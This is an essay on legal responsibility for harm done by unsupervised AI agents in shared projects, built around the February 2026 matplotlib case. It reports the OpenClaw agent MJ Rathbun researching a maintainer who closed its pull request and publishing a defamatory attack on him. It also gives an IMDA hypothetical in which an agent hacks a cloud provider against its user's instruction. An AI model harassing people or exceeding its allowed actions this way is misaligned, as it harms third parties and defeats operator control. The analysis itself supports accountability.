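# Responsibility for harm done by unsupervised AI agents in shared projects

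## The matplotlib case and the parties involved

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code-hosting site or a command line. People now run agents on shared projects, which many people contribute to and depend on under common rules. Some of these agents are unsupervised, meaning that no person reviews their actions on outsiders before those actions take effect. When such an agent harms someone, several people and companies have usually contributed, and each can blame the others. One person started the agent, a company trained its model, other programmers wrote the software around the model, and a website hosted the result. Negligence law, defamation law, new statutes and the projects' own rules all bear on who is responsible, and they do not all lead to the same answer.

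An early and unusually well-documented case began in February 2026, when an agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a small improvement to the open-source software matplotlib. A volunteer rejected it, and the agent published an attack on the volunteer.

### How an open-source project takes contributions

Matplotlib is a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Its code sits in a public repository on GitHub, a website that stores code and a record of every change to it. Anyone can read, copy and use the code, and many actuaries use it at work, according to Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*. Only the project's maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, can change the official version, and they decide which contributions to accept.

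A change often starts as an issue, a public note describing a fault or a possible improvement. To address it, someone makes a personal copy of the repository (a fork), edits the copy, and opens a pull request, a proposal that the project adopt the edits. Automated checks build the software and run its tests. A maintainer then reads the code, may ask for changes, and either merges the pull request into the official version or closes it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, called this sorting and reviewing a thankless task. Agents strain a project most at this stage because they can produce a plausible change in minutes, and a person still has to read it.

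Matplotlib's issue 31130 was labeled "good first issue", a label projects use for issues they keep for beginners. It proposed replacing `np.column_stack`, which joins arrays of numbers side by side, with a faster equivalent. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four blog posts, the maintainer Scott Shambaugh explained that he had found the speed-up, measured it and written it up himself, which took longer than making the change would have. He did this to give a newcomer a low-stakes way to learn how the project works.

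### How an OpenClaw agent runs

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, a free program that turns a language model into an agent. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* says OpenClaw made agents available to anyone who can type a WhatsApp message, whereas earlier frameworks required users to write code.

The agent's language model takes in text and produces text, and cannot act on the outside world by itself. OpenClaw gives it a list of tools. When the model's output contains a request to use one, for instance to run a command or fetch a page, OpenClaw carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to produce the next step. If the model has access to a GitHub account and a command-line program for GitHub, it can use the same loop to fix a bug, look up a stranger's history or publish a web page about them.

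A chatbot responds only when somebody types a message. OpenClaw also has a scheduler, which programmers call cron, that starts the loop at set times with nobody present. According to OpenClaw's *Automation and tasks*, the program keeps the schedule in a file on disk, so the jobs survive a restart. The agent therefore keeps working even if the operator who set up the jobs stops paying attention.

The agent's character comes largely from SOUL.md, a text file in ordinary English that the model receives at the start of each session. The model retains nothing between sessions, so this file and a few others serve as its memory. The agent can rewrite the file, and the stock version invites it to, provided it tells the user. In practice the changes may be slight. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes an agent whose file was still mostly the stock text, with a short added section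 on things it had learned. That is only one user's agent, and another agent working with different people or agents could change more.

### The incident

The account crabby-rathbun opened pull request 31132 on Tuesday 10 February 2026. In *First Open Source Contribution*, a post on its own blog, the agent recounts that it first used a script to replace all 52 uses of the slow function across 20 files, and that the automated build failed almost immediately because the replacement does not suit arrays of differing dimensions (Rathbun, 2026). The agent then cut the change down to three places where the swap was safe. The revised text of the request, copied in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, gave speed-ups of 24 and 36 per cent and credited both figures to Shambaugh's benchmarks in the issue.

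Shambaugh closed the request without assessing the code, saying that the issue was for human contributors. He later explained that matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code to limit the work for its volunteers, and that the teaching built into a good first issue is wasted on an agent. The maintainers later discussed the code and concluded that the gain was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth having, so they would not have merged the same change from a human either.

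*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a log the agent published, lists the steps of its response under the heading "Counterattack". The agent queried GitHub for Shambaugh's profile and past pull requests, and found at least seven accepted performance improvements. It compared one of these, a 25 per cent speed-up, with "my 36% speedup". It wrote a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of hypocrisy and attributing the refusal to ego and insecurity, and published it on a site that GitHub hosts. It then linked the post in a comment on the closed pull request, addressed to Shambaugh by his account name. When the link did not work, it deleted the comment and posted a corrected one. The log's lessons learned include "Research is weaponizable", and its next steps include watching whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down".

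Shambaugh compiled the agent's GitHub activity data with help from a reader and published it in his third post. The data show the agent running continuously for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and acting at regular intervals day and night. It published the attack eight hours into that run and an apology later in the same run, but left the attack online.

On Friday 13 February the technology news site Ars Technica published a story about the affair that attributed to Shambaugh's blog several statements he had never written or said, as 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reported. Shambaugh, whose blog blocks automated readers, guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and had generated plausible quotations instead. Ars Technica admitted that the quotations came from an AI tool. The site seems to have withdrawn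 the article within hours, since a reader copied onto Shambaugh's blog a staff message that announced the withdrawal and mentioned that it was Friday afternoon. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the withdrawal two days later, which may be when the editor's note replaced the article. It also reports that Ars Technica fired its senior AI reporter. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* criticized the editor's note for not explaining how the quotations came to be published.

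Meanwhile nobody claimed the agent, which kept sending code to other projects and writing about that work for six days after the attack. Around 17 February its operator came forward anonymously on the agent's blog. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to leave the account in place as a public record. By 21 February the agent's GitHub profile carried a notice that it would "cease all activity indefinitely", according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), and the operator was deleting the virtual machine and server the agent had used.

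### The operator's account

The operator described the project as a "social experiment". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* summarises its aim as seeing whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. The agent's instructions were to find bugs in scientific projects, fix them and open pull requests. According to the operator's account, which Shambaugh reproduced at length in his fourth post, the set-up gave the operator very little to do.

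The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data from leaks but did not protect anyone else. The operator had told it to create scheduled tasks for nearly everything: checking for mentions of its name, discovering repositories, copying them, committing changes, opening pull requests, and replying to issues. The agent managed the schedule itself. The operator also switched between several models from several providers. According to Shambaugh, this meant no single company had a full picture of what the agent was doing. It is hard to tell from the wording whether the operator intended this, and the answer would matter to anyone judging the operator's conduct.

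The agent's instructions also included keeping a website, posting often about its work and documenting its dealings on GitHub, so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages. The agent's public posts were therefore also its reports to the operator, who would see them at the same time as everyone else.

The operator says that when the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the usual reply was "you respond, dont ask me". Other replies were as short: "respond how you want", "any blog updates?" The operator denies having ordered the attack or having read it before the agent posted it. (A third denial is printed as "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", almost certainly with a "not" missing.) When the agent passed on the angry reactions to its post, the operator answered "you should act more professional" and, by this account, said nothing more. So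 the operator knew of the trouble, could message the agent, and left both the agent running and the post online. Whether the operator was legally careless would depend on these facts.

The operator also released the SOUL.md file. In place of the stock opening, which tells the model that it is "becoming someone", this version has "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" It tells the agent to have strong opinions, call things out, champion free speech, and not stand down: "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", it forbids being an asshole and leaking private matters, and allows everything else. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file is. It contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get a model past its safety training, and it never asks for malice.

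The MJ Rathbun file's omissions may matter more than its contents. A user's adapted copy of what looks like the stock file, posted as *SOUL.md*, includes a warning to be careful with anything public and the line "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." The MJ Rathbun file has neither. Someone or something removed them, unless the operator started from a version that never had them. Even if they had been there, they would have been requests to a language model, with no mechanism to block a post. The file's one rule, against being an asshole, did not stop the attack.

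### How much of this anyone can check

The pull request, the attack, the comment linking to it, the apology and the times of the agent's actions on GitHub are all public records. The operator's instructions, the text messages, the rotation of models, the lack of any review before publication and the SOUL.md file come from the operator's account. The agent published a matching copy of the file, without its last few lines, but this is weak corroboration because the operator controlled the agent's accounts. The post on the agent's blog shows that its author had access to the blog, but not that the author was telling the truth. According to the agent's profile, the machine most likely to hold fuller logs is gone. If the model providers kept logs, each would have only part of the record.

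Early on, 404 Media wrote that no one could tell from the information then online whether MJ Rathbun was an autonomous agent or a person pretending to be one. After reviewing the evidence, Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that there was no agent and a human was behind all of it.

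There is good evidence that no human was posing as the agent. Few people keep up regular activity for 59 hours, and long posts followed the research faster than a person could have typed them. The agent's prose also differs from the operator's in its spelling and type of apostrophe. This evidence does little to rule out a single message from the operator, who could have written to the agent at any time during the run. One line would have been enough to prompt the attack, and it need not have sounded vicious. A reader of Shambaugh's second post asked ChatGPT for an essay on the subject, in a request worded to hide its purpose. The resulting essay described the refusal of AI contributions as insecurity "masquerading as policy". The agent made a similar argument, although ChatGPT's essay named nobody and required no research into a real person's history.

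In support of the operator's account, Shambaugh points out that the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be surprising if a troll were directing it, and that there was little reason beforehand to expect the post to spread. Against it, he notes that the operator waited six days, offered a half-hearted apology, stayed anonymous and had good reason to play down their part. A cryptocurrency named after the agent appeared an hour or two after the story took off on the forum Hacker News. Shambaugh thinks it more likely came from opportunists.

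It is also unclear who wrote the personality file. Misspellings such as "1st ammendment" suggest that a person wrote at least some lines, while others read like machine text. The operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator started the file, the agent added to it, and nobody monitored the result closely.

Shambaugh argues that the exact scenario hardly matters, because harassment by agent is now easy whichever way it comes about. That seems right about public risk, but the scenario matters a great deal for assigning responsibility. The law treats someone who chose to order an attack quite differently from someone who left an agent alone and may at worst have been careless. The operator's account is a working assumption from here on, with roughly the likelihood Shambaugh gives it.

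### The harm

The harm was mainly to Shambaugh's reputation. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog and had not read his account or the full GitHub discussion. His estimate was an impression, not based on a systematic sample, and comments are a poor guide to what most readers think, but they do show that the post persuaded some strangers. Ars Technica, which people trust more than an unknown blog, then published invented quotations.

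He also lost time, including hours spent drafting a reply on the day of the attack. He considers himself lucky that he already knew what an OpenClaw agent was, had removed his personal details from data brokers and frozen his credit reports, and understood that an obsessive human was unlikely to turn up at his door. He appears to have written on Hacker News that the attack would have devastated most other people's lives, and that copycats might still devastate his. None of the published accounts reports that he lost his job or any money, so branches of law that start from measurable damage are harder to apply here than in a case where an agent deletes a company's database.

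### The parties

The same roles recur whenever an agent does harm in a shared project.

| Role | Meaning | In the matplotlib case |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person or organisation that sets an agent running and gives it goals, accounts and permissions; legal texts often say "deployer" or "user" | An anonymous individual |
| Model provider | The company or group that trains and supplies the model | Several, none of them named |
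| Framework provider | The maker of the software that turns a model into an agent | The OpenClaw project |
| Host platform | The service on which the project or the agent's output lives | GitHub |
| Maintainer | A person who decides which contributions a project accepts | Shambaugh and his colleagues |
| Affected party | Anyone harmed by the agent who did not choose to run it | Shambaugh |
| Human of record | A named person who has accepted responsibility for what an agent does in a project | Nobody |

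GitHub has two roles, since it hosted both the project and the blog that attacked one of the project's maintainers. Shambaugh also has two, and they are connected, because the agent attacked him over a decision he made as a maintainer. The model providers are the hardest to place. Shambaugh observed that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such attacks when used through their own websites, yet some provider's model wrote this one, and because the agent rotated between several, nobody outside can say whose. Ars Technica is not on the list. It published falsehoods of its own, but the people responsible were named, and Shambaugh cited it as an example of accountability working: readers knew whom to blame, the reporter apologised, and the publication had a reputation to repair. Nothing comparable happened with the agent because the last row of the table is empty.

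### Kinds of responsibility

Being responsible for the attack can mean several things. A party is causally responsible if its conduct helped to bring the attack about. Causal responsibility alone does little to distinguish the parties in the table, because almost all of them qualify, including Shambaugh, without whose refusal there would have been no post.

Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, and it depends on what a person knew and could have done. In his third post, Shambaugh quotes a comment in which the agent's account argued that an operator is unlike a boss, because a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate who misbehaves, while an operator can only add a note to the agent's prompt. The comment is muddled, as it seems to treat the agent and the operator as the same. An operator can also switch the agent off, as this one later did.

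Professional responsibility is what a person owes under the standards of a trade or community, and peers or employers impose the penalty. The firing at Ars Technica is an example. Actuarial Review supposes that if agents began writing its articles, or writing and taking the profession's exams for actuaries, other volunteers would quickly identify and discipline the people who created the agents. Open-source software has no licensing body, and its members would find it hard to discipline someone whose name they don't know.

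Legal responsibility, or liability, means that a court can order someone to pay compensation or to stop what they are doing. Liability does not always match blame. A company may have to pay even if it did nothing wrong, and a person who behaved badly may owe nothing because no rule covers what they did. The agent cannot be liable under the law of the United States, England, the European Union or Singapore, because none of them recognises software as a legal person. Any claim must therefore be brought against a human being or an organisation, and there are a few standard ways to do this.

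Negligence is the general law of carelessness. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty to take care, that the defendant breached it by falling below the standard of care (the level of caution the law or a profession demands), that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. The claim fails if any of these elements is missing. When considering causation, courts also ask whether the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have anticipated that kind of harm.

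Under strict liability, a party can be liable for harm even if it was not careless. A manufacturer whose defective product injures someone may have to pay however careful it was, and many legal systems treat the keeper of a dangerous animal the same way. The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, or that the animal was of the relevant kind, and that it caused the injury.

Vicarious liability makes one person legally responsible for a wrong that another person committed. The usual example is an employer whose employee injures a customer in the course of the job. Despite the resemblance, the doctrine does not fit an operator and an AI agent, because it requires a second person who did wrong and the law does not treat an AI agent as a person.

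Contract law was of little use to Shambaugh because he had no agreement with the operator. Many of the other parties do have contracts with each other, since anyone who opens a GitHub account or pays for access to a model accepts terms of service. Those terms can determine who bears a loss once somebody else has established it. Defamation, the wrong that most closely fits the agent's post, has separate rules on what a publisher knew or intended.

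Two official papers from 2026 address these questions for AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an expert group of English lawyers, issued a legal statement in July on how the existing private law of England and Wales applies to harm caused by AI. Courts may find the statement persuasive, but it does not bind them. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government body that oversees the country's digital sector, published a discussion paper in May on who should answer for the actions of AI agents.

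## Is leaving an agent unsupervised a form of professional negligence?

The operator of MJ Rathbun gave the agent a blog and a GitHub account, and mostly told it not to ask for help. A solicitor who let a trainee send out letters unread would be in trouble, and perhaps the operator should be too. The comparison holds up fairly well as a moral judgement. It is harder to apply in law, because courts have a separate method for deciding whether a professional was careless, and that method might help the operator more than it helps Shambaugh.

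### Two standards of care

In an ordinary negligence case, the court compares what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done in the same position. Inexperience is no excuse. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Bryan Choi, 2024) gives the example of a newly licensed teenager, who has to drive as carefully as any other driver. Evidence of what most people do is relevant but not decisive. If a whole industry takes too few precautions, a jury can find any member of it careless.

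American malpractice law replaces reasonable care with "customary care". The jury decides what the profession's practice was and whether the defendant followed it, but may not ask whether the practice was sensible. *Software as a Profession* (Choi, 2020) describes how this works at trial. An expert witness must testify about what practitioners actually do, and saying that they would have acted differently is not enough. Where competent practitioners disagree, following a minority school of thought is a defence. Where no settled practice exists, the claim may fail because there is no custom to depart from. Juries can do without an expert only for blunders that anyone would recognise, such as amputating the wrong arm or leaving a sponge inside a patient.

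The English version comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A patient broke bones during electroconvulsive therapy without muscle relaxants, when doctors disagreed about whether to use them. Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* summarises the Bolam test as holding that professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts as proper. Since *Bolitho v City & Hackney Health Authority* (1998), that opinion must also withstand logical analysis. An English judge can therefore reject a practice that an American jury would, in theory, have to accept.

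*AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) argues that a professional community may expect more than a jury would in some respects and less in others, so it is a fallacy to describe the professional standard as a higher one, as lawyers often do. Choi thinks the professional standard exists because doctors lose patients and lawyers lose cases however careful they are, and jurors blame them too easily afterwards. Not everyone agrees that doctors still need this protection, and some American courts have been reconsidering it.

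### Professionals and the work they hand over

A professional who delegates work usually remains responsible for it. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), one of the cases Choi cites, the California Supreme Court noted that a surgeon had been held liable when an assisting nurse left a sponge in a patient. Telling the nurse to count the sponges did not relieve the surgeon of responsibility. This makes sense because the patient relied on the surgeon, probably never chose the nurse, and was unconscious and so could not supervise anyone.

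English law goes further for some organisations and imposes a non-delegable duty, so they can hire others to do the work but remain liable if those others do it carelessly. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), National Health Service hospital trusts will owe this duty when they use AI. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) lists non-delegable duties among the subjects that the taskforce (UKJT) expanded after consulting on a draft. These duties could apply where vicarious liability does not, because they belong to the organisation itself. A court would still have to decide what counts as careless work by a machine.

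The UKJT regards AI as a tool like any other when individual professionals use it. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* quotes the taskforce's examples of poor use. Professionals should investigate a system before using it for clients, especially if it is new or comes from an untested provider. They should make sure someone has tested it for the task, and be able to explain broadly how it works. A solicitor who puts a client's confidential papers into an insecure system is very likely in breach of duty, and a professional who does not oversee a system's outputs probably is too. The law firm DAC Beachcroft says professionals are also likely to face allegations that they chose an unsuitable model.

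The UKJT says that a professional may also be negligent for not using AI if a reasonable colleague of similar rank and specialism would have used it. Its example is a solicitor who handles a case with a vast number of documents and never tells the client that AI could help to review them. The Master of the Rolls, one of England's most senior judges, told negligence barristers in a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary that when AI can help to diagnose skin cancer, doctors may be as liable for ignoring it as for using it wrongly. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* points out that the failure to use AI must still have caused a foreseeable loss.

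Oversight here means more than glancing at the output. An article in the Law Gazette predicts that future claims will more often concern a persuasive analysis that nobody questioned closely enough than a case that a model invented. By that standard, the MJ Rathbun operator, who says they read nothing before publication, would have almost no defence. But these examples all involve a professional with a client or patient, and it is doubtful that the operator was a professional.

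### Programmers in the American courts

American claimants have tried to sue programmers for malpractice since at least the 1970s, and courts have almost always refused to allow it. Choi collected decisions under the law of nine states, including New York, Texas and Ohio. In *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992), a dispute over custom billing software, the court found that programmers had too few of the marks of a profession, which it said included long formal training, a licence, a code of ethics stricter than that of the ordinary marketplace, a system of discipline, and a duty to put social responsibility before money. In *Superior Edge v. Monsanto* (2014), another court relied partly on the lack of state licensing and standard training.

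No American state requires software developers to hold a licence. The national body that sets engineering exams introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013, but only 81 people took it in the first five sittings, and in 2018 the body announced that it would drop the exam.

The courts have not been entirely consistent. In 1986 an Indiana appeal court suggested, in a remark that did not decide the case, that programmers resemble doctors and lawyers because they hold themselves out as having special skills. English law is closer to this view. The judge in *Bolam* described the standard as that of the ordinary skilled person "exercising and professing to have that special skill", a description that does not require a licence.

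Choi thinks the American list of traits is a poor test. Medicine and law had little prestige and weak training when courts first developed malpractice rules for them, so licences and gentlemanly conduct cannot have been the reason for the rules. Other occupations later gained most of the traits and still did not qualify.

### Choi's case for software, and his doubts about AI

Under his own test, Choi would apply customary care to work in which uncertain science requires practitioners to use judgement and makes bad outcomes unavoidable, but which society needs anyway. An occupation can also stop qualifying. As the science of construction improved, courts became more willing to judge architects and engineers by ordinary reasonable care.

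He argues that software meets all three conditions. Even the developers of safety-critical systems have no reliable way to show that a large program is free of dangerous errors, and people can't easily avoid the effects of bad code. He illustrates the difference between the standards with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software pushed two aircraft into fatal dives. The software relied on a single sensor, and the team expanded its functions late in the approval process without triggering a full new review. A jury applying reasonable care might well condemn both decisions. Under customary care, the jury would ask whether the developers followed the formal standard for avionics software and the informal habits of that specialism. They may have, since practices that shock an outsider can be routine in the field, but Boeing's hurried process may have fallen short even of the trade's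 own standards.

Choi argues that any workable standard would be an improvement, even if this one may seem to favour the industry, because developers have enjoyed something close to immunity. Trials would also force experts to testify about what good practice is, which the field has never settled. The weakness is that if bad practices were common in the field, developers could cite them as a defence. Choi admits that members of a profession may protect one another, but thinks a reasonable-care standard has been available for decades and has produced nothing.

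He is less sure about people who build AI models. Conventional programmers write each line of code for a purpose. An AI modeller chooses a learning algorithm, settings and data, and training then produces the model. This leaves fewer human decisions to examine, and modellers can often measure errors more easily than programmers can. Experts might therefore agree on common standards, and then ordinary reasonable care would be enough. Where modellers still rely on folk wisdom, he sees a strong case for customary care.

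Choi had the most difficulty with his third condition. In *AI Malpractice* he wrote that AI services were not yet essential, and compared them with early aviation. In 1938 the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, classed flying as ultrahazardous, partly because it was neither a common nor an essential means of transport. He concluded that strict liability suited AI for the time being. This argument is now somewhat dated, because agents have become common, though not necessarily essential. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), the discussion paper from Singapore, lists coding assistants, customer service agents and workflow agents among those that companies already use. Choi was less committed to strict liability in his September 2024 essay, where he called customary care arguably the better fit because practices were changing so quickly.

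For an AI developer facing a claim, the choice would have these effects.

| Issue | Reasonable care | Customary care |
|---|---|---|
| What the jury decides | Whether the developer took sensible precautions | Whether the developer followed accepted practice |
| The whole industry is lax | The jury can still find the developer careless | Following the lax practice is normally a defence |
| Experts disagree | The jury can prefer one view | Following any recognised school is enough |
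| The loss is purely financial | The claim often fails | The claim can usually go ahead |
| A contract disclaims liability | The disclaimer may work | The disclaimer does not work |

A standard of customary care would make carelessness harder to prove but would allow claims that courts now reject. Many states also require an expert's certificate before a malpractice case can start, which makes suing more expensive. Developers would probably buy malpractice insurance, as doctors do.

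### The operator as a professional

Choi writes about people who build software and models. The MJ Rathbun operator built neither OpenClaw nor a model, and is closest to a professional who supervises the work of others.

The comparison with professional negligence has some merit. The agent offered changes to numerical code, which is specialised work, and people rely on matplotlib in their jobs. The risk of letting an agent act in public was known, since what looks like OpenClaw's stock personality file included an instruction to ask before acting externally when in doubt. The operator had isolated the agent from their own personal data, which suggests they had considered the risks, at least to themselves. They set the tasks, could have read every post, and could have stopped the agent at any time. A senior doctor or lawyer has similar powers over a junior, who, unlike the agent, has a career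 to protect.

One argument against calling this professional negligence is that nobody had engaged the operator. A malpractice duty mainly protects people who place themselves in a professional's care, and Shambaugh had rejected the agent's work. He was harmed by a blog post rather than by bad code, and a surgeon's duty to patients does not cover the surgeon's letters about strangers. As far as anyone knows, the operator held no licence, so an American court applying the usual list of traits would not treat the operator as a professional. Choi's test would not support the claim either, because society has no pressing need for an anonymous person's "social experiment" on volunteers.

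The operator also seems to be a hobbyist. If courts adopted customary care for software, Choi would consider an exception for casual hobbyists and academic researchers. But he says in his later essay that under ordinary negligence, an unpaid hobbyist who builds AI models would have to meet the same standard as a paid expert. The same reasoning should apply to people who run agents.

The lack of settled custom matters most. In February 2026, agents that almost anyone could start and leave running were new, and their operators had not agreed on how closely to watch them. If a court treated the operator as a professional, the operator could call an expert to say that many competent people leave agents unattended. In the United States, that testimony might end the claim. An English judge could ask whether the practice withstands logical analysis, but would still start from what operators think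 acceptable. Under ordinary negligence, common practice does not excuse carelessness. Shambaugh would therefore do better not to call the operator a professional.

He would still have to show what a reasonable operator does. For a general-purpose assistant sold to the public, the IMDA group of lawyers, officials and industry representatives suggested the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". They worried that constant monitoring could be too heavy a burden for such a person, who cannot know when the agent will do something unexpected. Someone who set up a virtual machine, scheduled jobs and switched between models from several providers hardly fits that description. The group accepted that the law could expect more of some users than others, as it does with executive and non-executive directors. American courts can also take a defendant's unusual skill into account.

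Codes of ethics offer some evidence of what careful people in computing think they owe to others. Under the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) code, rewritten in 2018, members must avoid harm, including unjustified damage to reputation, and people who cause harm unintentionally should undo or reduce it as far as they can. Another provision fits autonomous agents well. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, those responsible should reassess them often as the system changes in use, or should not deploy it. Under the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) code, members promise not to injure other people's reputations by false or malicious actions.

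The operator's conduct compares badly with these rules, since they left the post online after learning of the angry reaction. But neither society can discipline a non-member, and nothing suggests the operator belonged to either. Courts do not treat breach of a code as negligence in itself. In *Hizey v. Carpenter* (1992), a case about lawyers, the Washington Supreme Court let experts rely on an ethics rule in their opinions if they also addressed the legal duty of care. A code is also weak evidence of custom if practitioners ignore it. In a 2018 study that Choi cites, Andrew McNamara and colleagues found no sign that the ACM code affected developers' ethical decisions.

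### Whether an operator owes strangers any care

A careless operator is liable in negligence only if they owed a duty of care to the person harmed. Professionals rarely dispute that they owe their clients this duty, but Shambaugh was a stranger to the operator, who could dispute owing him one.

In the United States, a claimant should have little difficulty establishing a duty of care. According to Choi, modern courts tend to recognise a general duty not to create unreasonable risks for others, and defendants usually don't contest it. Negligence law does limit which injuries count. It covers bodily harm and property damage, but often not lost profits or distress without physical harm. Claimants can recover for damage to reputation through defamation. Shambaugh mainly lost time and suffered damage to his reputation, so his American negligence claim would be weak even if the operator clearly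 owed him a duty of care. A project might have a stronger claim if an agent had deleted its files, although courts have sometimes treated lost data as purely financial loss.

In Singapore, the claimant must show that the damage was foreseeable and that their relationship with the defendant was close enough (proximity). The court then considers whether policy reasons weigh against a duty. The IMDA group tested these requirements on an imaginary case. Alice tells a personal assistant agent from company Y to sign her up for a popular class at midnight. The agent needs her details from a document stored with cloud provider Z, whose service is down for maintenance. Alice had told it to ask her before doing anything drastic, but she is asleep and the class may fill up, so the agent hacks into Z. This exposes the private documents of Z's other customers, and some of those customers suffer identity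 theft.

Members generally agreed that carelessness by any of the companies or by Alice could foreseeably cause damage. They were less sure about proximity, because even if Y was best placed to prevent the hacking, it had no particular relationship with Z or Z's customers. If Y owed them a duty, it might owe one to the world at large, and courts avoid such open-ended liability. However, the group noted that companies intend their agents for wide use and that people expect them to fix security flaws. Some members also argued that control can create proximity, because someone who decides where, when and how an agent runs ought to have the possible victims in mind.

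The argument from control is much stronger against the MJ Rathbun operator than against Y. A company that sells an assistant to the public does not know which cloud provider the assistant may one day attack. The Rathbun operator chose scientific software projects for the agent to work on and told it to send them code and answer the replies, so the projects' maintainers were the people most certain to deal with it. They form a limited group, even if the operator did not know their names, so a court could recognise a duty to them without recognising one to everybody. A court would probably recognise that duty more readily for a corrupted repository than for a hostile blog post, because negligence claims over words could bypass the defences that defamation law gives to speakers.

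The UKJT seems less concerned than the Singapore group about cases involving strangers. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* interprets the UKJT's position as meaning that developers and deployers are likely to be liable in England for harm that AI causes while acting autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. However, this is a law firm's summary, and few such cases have reached the courts.

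### What reading the posts would have cost

Suppose that the operator did owe Shambaugh reasonable care. A court would then have to decide whether a reasonable operator would have read the agent's posts before they went out. American lawyers often approach this kind of question with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man who should have been looking after it had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand compared three quantities: the cost of a precaution (*B*, for burden), the probability of harm without it (*P*), and the size of the loss (*L*). Leaving out the precaution is careless if

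*B* < *P* × *L*

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand concluded that a barge owner should have kept someone on board during working hours. Under his formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the severity of that harm. Courts seldom do this calculation, and English judges weigh similar factors without writing them as a formula. The formula is useful mainly because applying it makes people state their assumptions.

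These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose the operator's time is worth $30 an hour and an average public post or comment takes two minutes to read. *B* is then $1. If one post in 10,000 does $20,000 of damage to someone's reputation, *P* × *L* is $2, which is more than *B*, so the operator should read the posts.

However, an operator who reads every post will still miss some harmful ones, so the cost of reading should be compared with the loss it would prevent. If the operator would catch three-quarters of the harmful posts, reading saves $1.50 per post and is still worth its $1 cost, but it isn't if they would catch fewer than half. The result also depends heavily on *P*. At one harmful post in 50,000, the expected loss is only 40 cents per post, so an operator who read everything would be doing more than the formula requires.

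Averages obscure the fact that most of a coding agent's posts are routine and the danger lies in the few about people. The attack on Shambaugh ran to about 1,100 words, which takes perhaps five minutes to read, at a cost of $2.50. Suppose that one in a hundred posts criticising a named person does $20,000 of damage. The expected loss is then $200 per post. Even if that estimate is fifty times too high, the expected loss is $4, which is still more than the cost of reading the post. An operator could let routine comments through and hold anything about a named person for review, much as the IMDA group suggested keeping human approval for the more significant decisions.

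The operator might reply that *B* includes more than reading time, because a human editor would have spoiled an experiment meant to test whether an agent could contribute on its own. Courts do consider the value of what a defendant was trying to do. But the operator could have tested whether the agent could fix software without letting it publish essays about the people who rejected its work.

The operator could also have taken easier precautions. Keeping the line about asking before acting externally might not have worked, but it would have taken no effort. Once people had complained, the harm was already happening, and the operator could have deleted the post in a few minutes. Failing to do so is easier to criticise than failing to read every post in advance. However, it could make the operator liable only for harm after the complaints, and many people had already read the attack by then.

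Now suppose the operator runs a hundred agents, each publishing 20 posts and comments a day, and the original figures of $1, one in 10,000 and $20,000 still apply.

| | One agent | A hundred agents |
|---|---|---|
| Posts and comments per day | 20 | 2,000 |
| Reading time per day | 40 minutes | About 67 hours |
| Cost of reading per day | $20 | $2,000 |
| Expected loss per day | $40 | $4,000 |
| Chance of at least one seriously harmful post in 30 days | About 6% | Over 99% |

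With a hundred agents instead of one, the cost of reading and the expected loss both grow a hundredfold, so comparing them gives the same result. An operator who cannot read for 67 hours a day still has little excuse for reading nothing, because they could pay about eight people to do it, run fewer agents, or stop most of them from publishing. Somebody with one agent might sincerely believe that nothing bad will happen this month, and would probably be right, but that belief is no longer reasonable with a hundred agents.

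Running many agents can also require precautions that would be excessive for a hobbyist. An automatic filter that holds back posts about named people might cost $3,000 a month, regardless of the number of agents, and prevent half of the expected loss. The formula would not require the filter for one agent, where it would save $600 a month, but would require it for a hundred agents, where it would save $60,000.

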